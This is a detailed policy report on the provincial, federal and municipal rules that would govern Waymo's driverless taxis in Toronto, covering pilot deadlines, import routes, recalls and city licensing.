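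The truck rules also bear on whether a paid ride can be a test, because they expressly allow trucks to "engage in commercial activities during testing". The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 161/25*, the regulation behind the truck pilot, makes its permission depend on the owner's approval to test and omits the car regulation's phrase "only for testing purposes". Ontario can evidently permit commercial work during a pilot when it chooses to, which strengthens the view that Waymo cannot run a paid public service under the present car rules.

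### What happened with earlier approvals

Gatik and Loblaw have already tested without a driver in Ontario, so Waymo would not be the first. Burns, in slides for Canadian transport administrators, describes their Toronto-area trial as the first fully driverless trial in Canada. Gatik was still an active participant in June 2025, along with the University of Waterloo and the parts maker Magna. Most of the fifteen organizations that had joined since 2016 were no longer active by then, many because they had met their testing goals, according to the Ministry's slides.

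Gatik's experience shows that a company can get through Ontario's driverless process and keep operating, but it is only a partial guide to Waymo's chances. Burns lists "middle-mile freight" (deliveries between warehouses and shops) among the uses that companies have tried in Canada. A company carrying groceries on regular routes can study every junction in advance and avoid difficult streets. A taxi has to pick up and drop off passengers where they choose, and those passengers may be frightened or ill. A Registrar could therefore approve Gatik's trucks and still want much more evidence about Waymo's cars.

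The 2021 shuttle crash in Whitby, a town in Durham Region east of Toronto, is the most serious setback so far. Tech Newsday's *Waymo eyes Canada as next market for robotaxi expansion* reports that Ontario halted a self-driving shuttle pilot after a crash in Durham Region injured the attendant on board. BNN Bloomberg's *Could self-driving rideshare vehicles be coming to Toronto?* reports that a self-driving shuttle project began in 2021 and ended that year, after a collision and the closure of the supplier.

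BNN Bloomberg does not report whether the software or the attendant was driving when the shuttle crashed, and the crash's relevance to Waymo depends on which it was. If the software was driving, the crash is evidence that a person aboard cannot always prevent a collision, and a remote overseer would probably have had even less chance of preventing this one. If the attendant was driving, the crash is evidence about the attendant's training or the shuttle's manual controls, and reveals almost nothing about automated driving.

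The shuttle project ended after one injury, and Waymo should expect a similar crash during its own tests to bring at least a pause. The crash is not a measure of Waymo's technology, though, since the shuttle was a different vehicle from a different supplier.

### What is public about Waymo's own approval

Waymo was not among the provincial pilot's three active participants in June 2025. BNN Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that the company had told Mayor Olivia Chow's office it planned to apply. Waymo announced its approval on 16 October, so the Registrar probably signed the form between those dates.

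The approval covers at least manual driving and testing. If the Ministry used its standard form, Waymo has also accepted the general conditions in Part A.

Waymo's announcement left out most of the details that would show how cautious the Registrar has been, such as how many cars Waymo may test, on which streets, at what hours and in what weather, and whether the Registrar added conditions to the standard ones. Some secrecy is reasonable, particularly about cybersecurity, but it is hard to see why a limit on driving in snow or school zones would need to be confidential.

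Waymo has not announced an application for driverless testing. If it applies, the city should learn of the application before the first test, through the written notice and the interaction plan. Residents may first learn of it from Waymo or from the sign on a driverless car's windshield.

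## What rule will govern driverless rides after October 2027?

Ontario's pilot regulation ends on 13 October 2027, at least eleven weeks before Waymo's first public rides, and the provincial cabinet almost certainly cannot extend it again. Driverless cars will therefore need a new rule in 2028. Cabinet could probably make one without a vote in the legislature, and the rule could allow fares, but it is harder to tell whether cabinet wants to do this. Forster described the pilot program's future as uncertain on 9 October 2026, a week before Waymo announced its plans.

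### How the end date moved

The pilot began on 1 January 2016 as a ten-year project, so it was due to end at the start of 2026. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 268/25* (2025) extended the pilot to 13 October 2027. Cabinet made the regulation on 27 November 2025. It took effect that day, and the government published it online the next day.

The automated-vehicle pilot's extension is an odd length, 21 months and 12 days. The pilot was already ten years old, and a legal limit left much less room to extend it than Ontario's cargo e-bike pilot had. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Cargo Power-Assisted Bicycles Pilot Extension* proposed giving that pilot five more years, to 1 March 2031, when its first five were about to run out.

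### The twelve-year limit

Cabinet makes pilot regulations under section 228 of the Government of Ontario's *Highway Traffic Act* (1990). Subsection 6 requires each regulation to set its own end date, "no later than the twelfth anniversary" of its filing. Baker's *Appendix 2* gives the automated-vehicle regulation's filing date as 13 October 2015. Cabinet set the regulation to end on 13 October 2027, the last day the Act allows.

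The end date depends on when the twelve years start. Twelve years from the pilot's launch would have run to 1 January 2028, and twelve years from the day cabinet made the regulation would have run to 16 September 2027. The explanatory note to the Government of Ontario's *Transportation Statute Law Amendment Act, 2005* (2005), which created section 228, describes the period as running from the making of a regulation. But the note is not part of the law, and under the section itself the period runs from filing. The section's wording on this point was the same in the June 2025 version of the Act as in 2005.

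The argument that each amendment is a newly filed regulation, and so restarts the time limit, would be weak. It would make the limit meaningless, because cabinet could extend any pilot indefinitely by making a trivial amendment every few years.

Cabinet doesn't seem to read the section that way either. Three weeks after extending the automated-vehicle pilot, it filed *O. Reg. 385/25* (Government of Ontario, 2025), which extended the pilot for three-wheeled vehicles to 12 February 2028, also its twelfth anniversary. Cabinet probably wouldn't have stopped at twelve years both times if it had believed it could go further.

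### What if Ontario does nothing?

If the regulation lapsed, the ban on automated cars would end along with the exception for testing, because the regulation contains both.

If the pilot regulation lapses, Waymo might be able to argue that its cars are ordinary cars under the Highway Traffic Act, provided a licensed person sits in the driver's seat. Running them with the seat empty would be much harder to defend. The cars would also lose their current exemption from the rule that treats driving with nobody in the driver's seat as a stunt. Waymo could reply that a rule about drivers does not apply to a car without one. That might be right, but no sensible company would open a taxi service on that argument alone, and insurers would presumably want a firmer legal basis. The special rule that lets an injured person recover damages from the owner of a driverless car would also end, which is a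 good reason for the province not to let the regulation lapse.

So doing nothing is unlikely to produce a driverless service. Ontario has four realistic ways to avoid a lapse.

| Route | Who decides | How long a comparable step took | Could it allow paid driverless rides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new pilot regulation | Cabinet | About nine and a half months for heavy trucks | Yes, for up to twelve years |
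| A permanent regulation for a class of vehicles | Cabinet | No close precedent | Probably, once wider powers passed in 2024 are in force |
| A new statute | The legislature | About six months for the 2024 changes to the Highway Traffic Act, plus time for regulations | Yes, with no end date |
| A longer time limit, then another extension | The legislature, then cabinet | About six months, then as little as a day | No, unless cabinet also changed the "testing purposes" rule |

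### A second pilot

The easiest route is another pilot regulation. Section 228 limits how long each regulation can last, but does not prevent cabinet from making a second one on the same subject. A court would probably accept a second regulation even if it repeated the old text, because the deadline applies to "a regulation" and cabinet would at least have to decide again whether the experiment is worth continuing. A critic could still fairly call it an extension.

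Ontario's heavy-truck pilot is the obvious model for a rule on driverless rides. The ministry proposed it on 16 October 2024, according to the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais in *Ontario's newly proposed pilot program for automated commercial vehicle testing*. The ministry gave the public 29 days to comment, according to the Government of Ontario, and the regulation took effect on 1 August 2025 and runs for ten years.

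At the same pace, the ministry would have to publish a proposal by 28 December 2026 for a new rule to take effect when the old one ends. If it published by mid-March 2027, the new rule would take effect by 1 January 2028, but Waymo's authority to test would lapse for the eleven weeks in between.

These dates show how long the ministry has tended to take, not a legal minimum. Cabinet made and filed the 2025 extension in a day, but the ministry spent almost four years on its 2021 proposal to widen the pilot and then dropped it. A new regulation that copied the old testing rules could be quick. One that allowed robotaxi fares would raise questions about jobs, insurance and congestion, so the truck timetable is probably a better guide to how long it would take.

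Ontario's drafters could also start from the truck regulation, O. Reg. 161/25. It allows driverless operation and exempts it from the stunt rule. It also exempts a complying owner or driver from any provision of the Act that is inconsistent with the testing. Its liability rule is broader than the one for cars, which applies only when the vehicle is operating without a driver. Under the truck rule, an injured person can recover from the owner, operator or lessee whenever the automated controls were engaged, even if somebody was in the driver's seat.

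The truck pilot is a limited precedent because it was new. It covered heavy trucks, while the 2016 pilot covered passenger cars, light delivery vehicles and small shuttles. Ontario has shown that it will make a second regulation about automated vehicles, but it has not yet replaced a pilot that expired.

#### Would fares be lawful in a pilot?

Section 228 lets cabinet set up a project for "research into or the testing or evaluation of" anything relevant to highway traffic. The current car regulation is narrower, because it allows driving "only for testing purposes". Cabinet chose that restriction and could leave it out of the next regulation.

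The word "evaluation" could justify a pilot that carries the public, because a city can evaluate a taxi service only while passengers are using it for real trips. The city could then measure how long the cars block lanes while passengers get in or out, and whether people who use wheelchairs get worse service. Cabinet can also limit a pilot to certain companies, places or times of day, so it could allow approved companies to charge fares in part of Toronto with a fixed number of cars. This would look much more like an experiment than permission to operate anywhere in Ontario would.

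A taxi company challenging such a regulation might argue that ten years of ordinary business is not research. That argument would have some force if the ministry collected little data and never used it, but much less if the regulation stated what the ministry wanted to learn and required companies to report the relevant data.

Enforcement is a more practical difficulty. The Act sets the fine for breaking a pilot regulation at $250 to $2,500, so cabinet cannot raise it by regulation. A fine that small would not deter a company of Waymo's size. The Registrar's power to withdraw approval is the more serious penalty, but it becomes awkward to use once thousands of people rely on the service to get home. Conditions that reduce the fleet or bar it from certain streets would be easier to impose than a complete shutdown.

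A pilot regulation also overrides only the Highway Traffic Act and four related statutes. Those statutes do not include the law under which Toronto licenses vehicles for hire, so provincial permission to charge fares would not by itself remove the need for a city licence. The 2005 Act that created pilots also made it an offence to arrange a paid ride without a licence that a municipal by-law requires, with a fine of up to $20,000. That wording seems to cover an app that sends a car to a customer, whether or not the car has a driver.

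The Registrar granted Waymo's existing approval under the regulation that is about to end, so the approval would presumably end too. Cabinet could write a clause that carried existing approvals over. Otherwise Waymo would have to apply again, and any delay in the paperwork would take its test cars off the road.

### A permanent regulation

Cabinet may be able to avoid the twelve-year limit by using section 1.2 of the Highway Traffic Act instead of section 228. Section 1.2 already allows it to exempt a class of vehicles, or their owners and operators, from provisions of the Act and to attach conditions to the exemption. The time limit in section 228 does not apply to regulations made under section 1.2.

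An exemption can remove the rules that assume a human driver, but a robotaxi industry also needs rules on who may operate the cars, how much insurance they need and who is responsible when one stops on the streetcar tracks. The Government of Ontario's *Safer Roads and Communities Act, 2024* (2024) would fill most of this gap. It allows cabinet to create classes of vehicles, set standards for them, assign duties to owners and operators, and require insurance. Cabinet may define a class by "a use or uses to which a vehicle may be put", so driverless vehicles that carry passengers for payment could be a class.

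The wording is broad and doesn't exclude cars, but the legislature probably had smaller machines in mind, since the same Act removes the term "power-assisted bicycle" from the Highway Traffic Act.

These powers take effect only on a day the government sets by proclamation, and it had not set one by June 2025. A proclamation needs no further vote, so the government could use these powers to make a permanent robotaxi rule without a debate in the legislature, though that would be an uncomfortable way to settle a subject that affects so many people. A court might also want clearer authority for a whole licensing system than a general power over vehicle classes provides.

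The same 2024 Act repeals the subsections of section 228 that let a pilot require insurance and authorize things the law otherwise forbids, because the broader section 1.2 would contain similar powers. It does not change section 228's twelve-year limit. Once these changes take effect, a new pilot might have to rely on both sections, and its drafters would need to be careful about which section authorizes each part.

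Ontario has already moved one kind of automated car out of testing by regulation. From 2019, it excluded Level 3 vehicles from the pilot if their makers had built them with the system and they were eligible for sale in Canada, according to the Ontario Ministry of Transportation's June 2025 slides. This precedent is encouraging for Waymo but only partly applies. A Level 3 car has someone in the driver's seat who can be held responsible under ordinary law. If cabinet excluded Waymo's cars from the ban in the same way, there would be no driver to hold responsible.

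### A new law, or a longer limit

The legislature can do whatever cabinet can do and more. It could create a separate permit for each stage, as California has done. It could also set fines large enough to matter to a big company and require the ministry to publish crash reports.

The 2024 Act is a fair measure of how long it takes to pass a law. Transport minister Prabmeet Singh Sarkaria's bill had its first reading on 16 May 2024 and became law about six months later, on 19 November, according to myparliament.ca's *Safer Roads and Communities Act, 2024* (2024). But the bill made no progress from 28 May to 21 October, and once debate resumed, the legislature finished in just over four weeks. A majority government in a hurry could evidently take less than six months.

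A bill can pass without taking effect, as the unproclaimed sections of the same Act show. A licensing law for robotaxis would also need regulations, application forms and staff to review the applications. If Ontario introduced a bill in the spring of 2027 and took six months to pass it, the statute could be in place when the pilot ends, but the licensing system probably would not be. A short replacement pilot could cover the period until the system is ready.

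The legislature could extend the time limit on pilots by changing "twelfth" to a larger number in section 228, which would take one line in a larger bill. Cabinet could then postpone the end of the present pilot again. This would help Waymo continue testing but bring paid rides no closer, because the regulation would still allow driving only for tests. The government also has little apparent reason to ask the legislature for more time, since it can make a new pilot itself. The legislature amended section 228 in 2024 without changing the limit.

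For Waymo, the main difference between a second pilot and a statute is certainty. A ten-year pilot is long enough to pay for a fleet of cars, which wear out sooner than that. It is less reassuring to anyone considering building a depot, and a later cabinet could end it early without a vote. For the public, the case for a statute is stronger because elected members would debate the terms openly before driverless taxis became common, whereas a regulation can appear online the day after it takes effect.

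### What did the first pilot teach Ontario?

It makes sense to review the first pilot's results before choosing between these routes. The minister's evaluation was due by the end of 2025, about five weeks after cabinet extended the pilot.

It is unclear whether the minister met the deadline, and the duty to complete the evaluation does not require the minister to publish it. The ministry's slides from June 2025 give some idea of its thinking. They list eight "learnings", including "Public Acceptance", "Data Collection" and "Testing Costs and Commercialization", but only as headings, without findings such as whether people accepted the vehicles.

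Even a good evaluation of the pilot would have limited value for robotaxis, because few participants were still testing by June 2025 and the pilot's best-known driverless vehicles carried groceries. The ministry might have learned very little about carrying members of the public in driverless cars, even if it learned a lot about running a testing program.

Still, Ontario should publish the reports it has. The Ontario Ministry of Transportation has been collecting annual reports and collision reports for years, and in 2021 it promised to assess data "on an ongoing basis throughout the pilot". A second pilot on the same subject is hard to justify if nobody outside the government can see the results of the first.

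### Where does the government stand?

The evidence about Premier Doug Ford is second-hand. In April 2026, blogTO's *Doubts loom over Waymo taking over Toronto streets with robo taxis* summarized a *Toronto Star* report that both Ford and Toronto's mayor were concerned about local jobs. Ford was "reportedly aware of the optics" of letting an American technology company replace ride-hail drivers. The article did not quote him, and his government had not responded to the *Star*. This is weak evidence for predicting a cabinet decision, though the concern is believable in a province where so many people drive for a living.

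Six months later, the province let Waymo into the pilot. The Registrar formally made the decision, but the Highway Traffic Act has the Registrar act on the instructions of the minister and deputy minister. Ministers determined to keep Waymo out would hardly have let the approval pass without comment. McGrath judged on 20 October 2026 that the government was broadly in favour of automated vehicles, and the approval fits that judgement better than it fits the reports from April. It also fits a more cautious view, that the government allows tests with a person at the wheel because they have no downside for it and don't commit it to anything further.

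The ministry has been generally positive but vague about the next step. In June 2025 it told other Canadian transport administrators that it "continues to see AVs as a part of the future" and that testing would inform "long term decisions". In its truck proposal, it described monitoring the technology "before considering broader deployment". If it takes the same view of cars, it may prefer another long testing period over a commercial launch in 2028.

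Ontario's actions in 2025 also suggest that it was keeping its options open. In August it started the truck pilot and, a week later, abandoned the plan to widen the car pilot. In November cabinet extended the car pilot for all the time that remained. The government could have used those four months to propose a rule for robotaxis if it was eager for them, or let the pilot expire if it disliked the idea. Keeping its options open was reasonable when no robotaxi company had applied, but is less so now that Waymo's cars are on the street.

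The first public sign of a decision will probably be a notice on Ontario's Regulatory Registry, where the ministry asked for comments on the truck pilot. For Waymo, the important detail will be whether the proposed rule still includes the words "only for testing purposes".

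## What does the federal government require of Waymo's vehicles?

Waymo does not need a federal licence to run robotaxis in Toronto, and no federal official has to approve its driving software first. Its cars must meet Canadian safety standards to enter the country permanently, but those standards do not yet cover automated driving. The Jaguar should meet them fairly easily. Waymo could probably import the Ojai for testing, but it is much less certain that it could do so for a taxi service.

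### Certification without federal approval

Canada leaves certification to the companies that make and import cars, whereas in the European Union a regulator must approve a model before anyone can sell it (type approval). Under the Government of Canada's *Motor Vehicle Safety Act* (1993), a company may import a car only if it conforms to the standards that applied when the factory completed its main assembly. The company must also have evidence that the car conforms and keep records of its design, testing and performance on the road.

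The federal Minister of Transport can order a company to test its vehicles and hand over the results, and can ask for the means to read data that a vehicle has recorded. This data would be useful after a robotaxi crash because it may be the best account of what the software detected.

The Crown owns the national safety mark as a trademark, and the Minister authorizes companies to put it on vehicles that meet the standards. A company generally needs the mark on a Canadian-built vehicle before shipping it to another province. The Act does not require the mark on imported cars, but they must meet the same standards.

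The standards cover matters such as how well a car protects its occupants in a crash. A certified robotaxi has met the same requirements as a family car, so its certification is not evidence that the software will detect a cyclist.

### Four ways into Canada

Waymo could use several import routes, and the choice affects whether a car could later carry paying passengers.

| Route | Main condition | Open to a paid service? | Jaguar I-Pace | Ojai |
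|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary import | The car meets Canadian standards | Yes | Likely | Only with Canadian certification |
| Import after a retail sale in the United States | The importer has the car brought up to Canadian requirements and certified before registration | Yes | Possible | Doubtful |
| Temporary import | The importer uses the car only for testing or a similar purpose | No | Possible | Possible |
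| Exemption from a standard | The Minister agrees that it would help develop new technology or safety features | Yes, within its conditions | Probably unnecessary | Possible |

Waymo has not announced which route its Jaguars took. The main federal question for the Jaguar is whether the equipment Waymo added has affected its compliance. For example, the car might no longer comply if a roof sensor blocked a required lamp.

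Under the Act, altering a vehicle is part of manufacturing it if the work is done before the first retail sale. If Waymo buys finished Jaguars at retail and then converts them, the conversion probably falls outside this definition. But anyone who imports a car permanently must satisfy the basic standards, so Waymo could not rely on Jaguar's original certification if the conversion had invalidated it.

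### Who would recall a faulty robotaxi?

A company that learns of a safety defect in a vehicle's "design, manufacture or functioning" must notify the Minister and the vehicle's owner. This duty applies even if the vehicle breaks no standard. So a software fault that sends cars into closed construction lanes, like the one that led to a Waymo recall in the United States, could be a defect in Canada too.

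After a company gives notice of a fault, the Minister can order it to correct the fault by repairing or replacing the vehicle or refunding the owner. But the Minister must first consult the company, publish a preliminary decision and invite comments. If a fault were so dangerous that the cars had to come off the road that day, Ontario's Registrar could act faster by revoking Waymo's approval to test.

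The recall duties might not apply to Waymo, because they bind only a "company". The Act defines a company as a business that makes vehicles in Canada, distributes Canadian-made vehicles for resale, or imports vehicles "for the purpose of sale", which includes leasing. Waymo converts its cars in the United States and sells rides in them, so on a plain reading it would not be a company if it imported cars only for its own fleet. It also might be unable to apply for an exemption, because only a company can.

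Transport Canada may read the definition more broadly, and Waymo would have good reason to report a serious fault anyway. Waymo could also have one of its businesses import the cars and sell them to another, which would make the importer a "company" under the definition. But Ontario's pilot requires the business that tests a converted car to have converted it and to own it, so this arrangement could conflict with the province's rules. It would be better for Ottawa to state that a robotaxi operator has the same recall duties as a carmaker.

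### Could Waymo import the Ojai?

In May 2026, Waymo announced that selected riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix would be able to use the Ojai, a four-seat minivan, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). Zeekr, an arm of the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds the minivan.

The simplest way to bring the Ojai to Toronto is to import it temporarily. Before the vehicle arrives, the importer declares that it will be used only for a permitted purpose, such as testing or demonstration. The vehicle can stay for up to a year, or for another period the Minister sets. According to Transport Canada's *Guidelines for testing automated driving systems in Canada*, officials consider each case individually and may ask for evidence of a test plan. When the period ends, the importer must export or destroy the vehicle, or get permission to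 donate it to a museum or educational institution that will keep it off public roads.

Temporary imports would suit Ontario's present pilot but couldn't sustain a taxi business. For a permanent fleet, the Ojai would need either Canadian certification or an exemption.

A Waymo vehicle that operates in American cities may not meet Canadian standards. An American compliance label certifies that a vehicle conforms to American federal law, according to the Government of Canada's instructions on vehicle imports. The special import route for cars from the United States requires that the car was sold at retail there, and a vehicle built for Waymo's own fleet may never have been.

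If the Ojai failed a Canadian standard, the Minister could exempt the model for a set period. The exemption would have to promote new technology or safety features that are at least as good as those the standards require, and it could not substantially reduce the vehicle's overall safety. The Minister must publish each exemption, so the public could see what Ottawa had allowed and on what conditions.

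The Act's import rules do not exclude a car because it comes from China, but trade and security rules could still hinder its import. Canada put a 100% surtax on Chinese-built electric cars in October 2024, then agreed in January 2026 to admit a limited number at a much lower rate. Waymo's tariff would depend partly on whether customs officers treated the Ojai as Chinese or American after the work in Arizona.

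A security rule could matter more than a tariff. The United States restricts Chinese software and hardware in connected cars, which exchange data over wireless networks. If Canada applied a similar restriction, whether the Ojai was allowed would depend on who supplied its communications equipment and software. Waymo could probably bring a few Ojais to Toronto for tests, but it is too early to assume that it could run a fleet there.

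### Federal advice on testing

The guidelines, now in version 2.0, are advice. Transport Canada wrote them with provincial and territorial representatives to encourage consistent safety practices, but the provinces approve the trials, and provincial rules prevail where they differ from the guidelines. Some parts restate binding law, such as the import rules, but most describe what a company "should" do.

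The main advice is to make trials harder gradually. A company might start on a closed track, move to public roads and then try more difficult conditions. It may need to go back a stage, for example to test a major software update on a track or in simulation before returning to traffic. Transport Canada suggests "go/no-go" decisions, under which a trial advances only after the company meets specific safety objectives.

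Earlier testing elsewhere counts, so Waymo does not have to start over in Toronto. But the testing should take into account the weather, roads and traffic that the cars can reasonably be expected to encounter during the new trial.

Some of Transport Canada's advice is stricter than Ontario's published requirements. The department recommends that someone always supervise a driverless test vehicle, with a two-way communication link and an alarm if the automated system fails. Ontario's current wording does not clearly require constant supervision. After a crash that injures or kills someone, Transport Canada also recommends a pause in testing for the people and vehicles involved and a preliminary report within 24 hours. Ontario allows 10 days for the report.

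In its guidelines, Transport Canada is more sceptical of remote driving than of remote assistance. When it wrote them, it saw too little evidence that a person could safely drive a car remotely, beyond their line of sight, in mixed traffic at highway speeds. This concern does not apply directly to Waymo, which normally uses remote assistance.

#### When does a trial become a taxi service?

Transport Canada defines testing as temporary operation for "evaluation, demonstration or exhibition". It defines deployment as operating a market-ready vehicle that meets the federal standards or has an exemption, and the definition includes managing a fleet for taxi or ride-sharing services.

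Waymo's planned service for 2028 fits the definition of deployment much better. This distinction is good evidence of how federal officials would respond if Waymo tried to use temporarily imported cars as ordinary taxis, although it is not law. The guidelines leave the federal, provincial and territorial governments to develop the requirements for permanent deployment later.

Other federal laws apply whether Waymo is testing or selling rides. Its wireless equipment must meet federal technical and licensing requirements. Federal privacy law generally requires a business to get meaningful consent before collecting personal information. This is relevant to cameras inside the car and to the trip records of anyone who books a ride. It is harder to get consent from pedestrians whom the outside cameras record.

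### The global rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a vehicle-standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Countries voted on the same text under two treaties (Vorano, 2026, *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles*). Under the 1958 treaty, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. Canada belongs only to the 1998 treaty, which sets shared technical standards but does not require countries to recognize each other's approvals. It was one of 13 countries, including the United States and China, that voted under that treaty.

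The rules require an automated system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It partly answers the question Ontario asked in 2025 about how safe these vehicles should be. But the rules don't set a fixed crash rate for meeting the standard, so regulators would still have to judge whether a company had met it.

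A manufacturer would have to satisfy three main requirements:

- **Safety management system:** The company needs an audited process for finding and controlling risks, from the system's design to the end of its use.
- **Safety case:** It must present a structured argument, backed by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **In-service monitoring:** It must keep checking how the vehicles perform after they go into use, and report to the authorities.

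As part of the monitoring, companies must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operating conditions. This would warn regulators of problems before anyone was hurt, whereas Ontario's pilot regulation requires incident reports about collisions.

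The rules also require a data recorder and a way to shut the automated system down remotely. They assume that a car's software will not change its own driving behaviour by learning on the road, so a company would have to change that behaviour through controlled updates.

#### Will Canada adopt them?

Canada helped write the rules and supports them. Its representative promised to support monitoring of how they are put into practice, according to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Before the vote, Transport Canada told the public that if the forum adopted the text, Canada "must develop national regulations" that include all or part of it. The department can adapt the text to Canadian law and acknowledged that it might need new or amended legislation.

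The federal government has not given a date for domestic rules, but Vorano expects them "within the next few years". The government's consultation closed on 1 May 2026, and the next formal step may be a draft regulation for public comment, followed by a final one. The Motor Vehicle Safety Act allows a regulation to incorporate an international document by reference, which could save some drafting time.

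The wait may be long. According to Transport Canada's *New standards for hydrogen vehicles in Canada* (2025), the federal government was still consulting on safety standards for hydrogen vehicles in late 2025, although the United States and the United Nations already had them. The department may move faster on robotaxis because they are a much more urgent subject.

Ottawa will also have to decide who examines the evidence, because a safety case is less reassuring if only the company that wrote it judges it. Under the Act, regulations can require evidence of conformity "to the Minister's satisfaction", so a Canadian standard could include a federal review without abandoning self-certification altogether.

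A delay would not by itself stop Waymo from opening in 2028, because its cars would not have to meet a standard that had not been adopted. Even a standard adopted before then might not cover the first Toronto fleet. Under the Act, a car normally has to meet the standards in force when the factory completed its main assembly, so a Jaguar built before the new rules took effect might not have to meet them, even if Waymo later updated its software.

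## What can the City of Toronto decide?

Toronto cannot stop Waymo from testing on its streets, with or without a safety driver. The city will have more say when Waymo wants to sell rides, although the province can override much of what the city might do. In 2025, councillors learned how little control they have over testing when the car-parts maker Magna sent small driverless delivery vehicles into the west end.

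### The Magna trial

City of Toronto staff described Magna's plan in the report *Automated Vehicle Pilot Deployment in Toronto Under the Highway Traffic Act* (24 April 2025). The Ministry had already approved the trial under the pilot regulation that Waymo now uses. Staff wrote that the city had "no authority over its approval" and that the regulation did not let municipalities opt out.

The vehicle had three wheels and was about the size of a large cargo bike, with locked compartments for parcels and no room for a person. It drove at up to 32 km/h, kept to roads with a speed limit of 40 km/h or less, and made no left turns. Two people followed it in an ordinary car. One drove the car, and the other could stop the delivery vehicle or move it slowly to the side of the road. An operator elsewhere in Toronto could take full control of the delivery vehicle.

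If the Registrar required Waymo to use a chase car, Waymo would need more people for each test without a safety driver than with one. But Magna proposed the precautions itself, so they are a weak guide to what the Registrar would require. City staff asked the Ministry to write the precautions into the approval. They also asked it to keep the vehicles away from busy corridors, snow clearing, and the buses that replace subway trains during a shutdown. The Ministry had invited these comments but had not promised to act on them.

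Magna wanted up to 20 vehicles. The Ministry approved two, and Magna began deploying them on 26 May 2025, according to the City of Toronto's *Supplementary Report on the Automated Vehicle Pilot Deployment in Toronto* (2025). The Ministry asked the city to keep the approval and their correspondence about it confidential, so the public cannot tell which of the city's suggestions the Ministry accepted.

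Councillors objected to the secrecy as well as the vehicles. According to The Trillium's *Councillors raise concerns about province's self-driving vehicle pilot*, Dianne Saxe warned that deliveries would block traffic and that images of people's faces might go to the United States. Magna planned to blur licence plates but not faces, because the software uses a pedestrian's gaze to help predict whether that person will step into the road. Another councillor, Mike Colle, complained, "Basically, we can't say no."

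On 11 June, the infrastructure committee recommended a formal objection to the "secret permit", according to the City of Toronto's minutes, which have the same title as the April report. The committee also asked who could see the data, whether police could obtain it, and whether people could have their records deleted. On 26 June, council told staff to write to the province and to the federal and Ontario privacy commissioners. The commissioners replied, but their answers required no action from the city. Neither the Premier's office nor the Ministry had replied by 19 November, according to the City of Toronto's *Correspondence Update on the Automated Vehicle Pilot Program* (2025).

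Magna ended the trial that fall, and the city's update gives no reason. There is no evidence that council's objections or a safety problem led to this decision. Residents had reported that one vehicle would not turn right on a red light and that others hesitated at stop signs and construction signs, according to Global News' *Magna's automated vehicles faced construction and red light issues*. A provincial official said that nobody had reported a collision or road safety violation to the Ministry. City staff were not invited to observe the vehicles, so Toronto learned little from the trial.

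According to the April report, the shuttle that crashed in Whitby in 2021 was in manual mode, and its automated hazard protections were not engaged.

### Did the province take the city's advice?

In October 2025, Ontario proposed extending the pilot regulation, which gave the city another chance to ask for changes. In *Comments from the City of Toronto (COT) on the Proposed Extension* (Curtis, 2024), Ashley Curtis, the acting head of transportation services, asked the Ministry to limit each company's fleet until its vehicles could obey all the basic rules of the road. Curtis also wanted human oversight until the vehicles could deal with crossing guards and people directing traffic. (The letter is dated 2024, but the City Clerk's date of 22 October 2025 must be right because the letter discusses the Magna trial.)

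The letter listed faults including vehicles that veered out of their lane and one that shut down in traffic. Global News reports that these faults occurred in the city's 2021 shuttle trial, not in Magna's vehicles.

Five weeks later, cabinet extended the pilot without adopting any of these proposals. The amendment published by the Government of Ontario changed only the end date. The Ministry could still have used some of the city's ideas as conditions of Waymo's approval, but the city would be unwise to count on that.

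Toronto has no by-laws specifically about automated vehicles, according to the City's *Testing Automated Vehicles in Toronto*. The City has voluntary guidelines for the emergency and roadworks plan that a company must send before driverless testing.

### The licence to sell rides

Toronto's strongest power over Waymo comes from its vehicle-for-hire by-law, Chapter 546 of the Municipal Code. City Council created the chapter in 2016 through *By-law No. 575-2016* and has amended it since. The original text requires anyone running a taxi, limousine or app-based ride business to hold the matching licence.

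Waymo fits best in the city's category for private transportation companies, which includes companies such as Uber. The definition covers anyone who "offers transportation in a private vehicle-for-hire". Waymo could argue that its fleet vehicles are not "private", a word the by-law does not explain, but the definition is broad and a court would probably be reluctant to exclude a large ride company from it. Free rides for employees would not be "for hire", so Waymo probably would not need the licence until it charged for rides.

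A ride company pays a $22,581.68 application fee and 43 cents for each trip, including 10 cents for a wheelchair-access fund, according to the City of Toronto's *Private Transportation Companies*. For a million trips a year, Waymo would pay $430,000 in trip fees. It would avoid the fee of about $27 a year that ride companies pay for each driver.

The vehicle rules should cause little trouble. Cars need a safety inspection, and snow or all-weather tires from December to April. Zero-emission cars are exempt from the age limit, according to the City of Toronto's *Drivers for Private Transportation Companies*. The by-law originally required at least $2 million of insurance for each car, less than the $5 million that Ontario already requires for testing.

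Under the 2016 text, an applicant is entitled to a licence unless a listed reason for refusal applies, such as a danger to public safety or reasonable grounds to expect a breach of the by-law. The list does not include the loss of drivers' jobs or a mayor's opposition to robotaxis. A company facing refusal can ask for a hearing before the Toronto Licensing Tribunal, an independent body. If a licensed business poses an immediate danger, the city can suspend its licence for up to 14 days without a hearing.

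If a corporation operates without a licence, a court can fine it up to $100,000 for breaking the by-law and may add a special fine for the money it made, according to the City of Toronto's *Vehicle-for-Hire Set Fines*.

### Can a car without a driver follow rules about drivers?

The City wrote the by-law on the assumption that every car would have a driver. Drivers for ride companies need a city licence, approved training and three years' driving experience. Waymo could reasonably argue that these rules do not apply to a car without a driver. That argument is weaker for the duties the by-law places on the company itself.

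| Rule for ride companies | Could Waymo comply without a driver? |
|---|---|
| Let only licensed drivers carry passengers | Arguably, since nobody is driving |
| Tell the passenger the driver's first name before the trip | No |
| Put the driver's first name and city licence number on the receipt | No |
| Insure each trip from when a driver accepts it until the driver completes it | Probably, by insuring the car at all times |
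| Record how long each driver waits for requests and travels to pick-ups | Only if the city counts cars instead |

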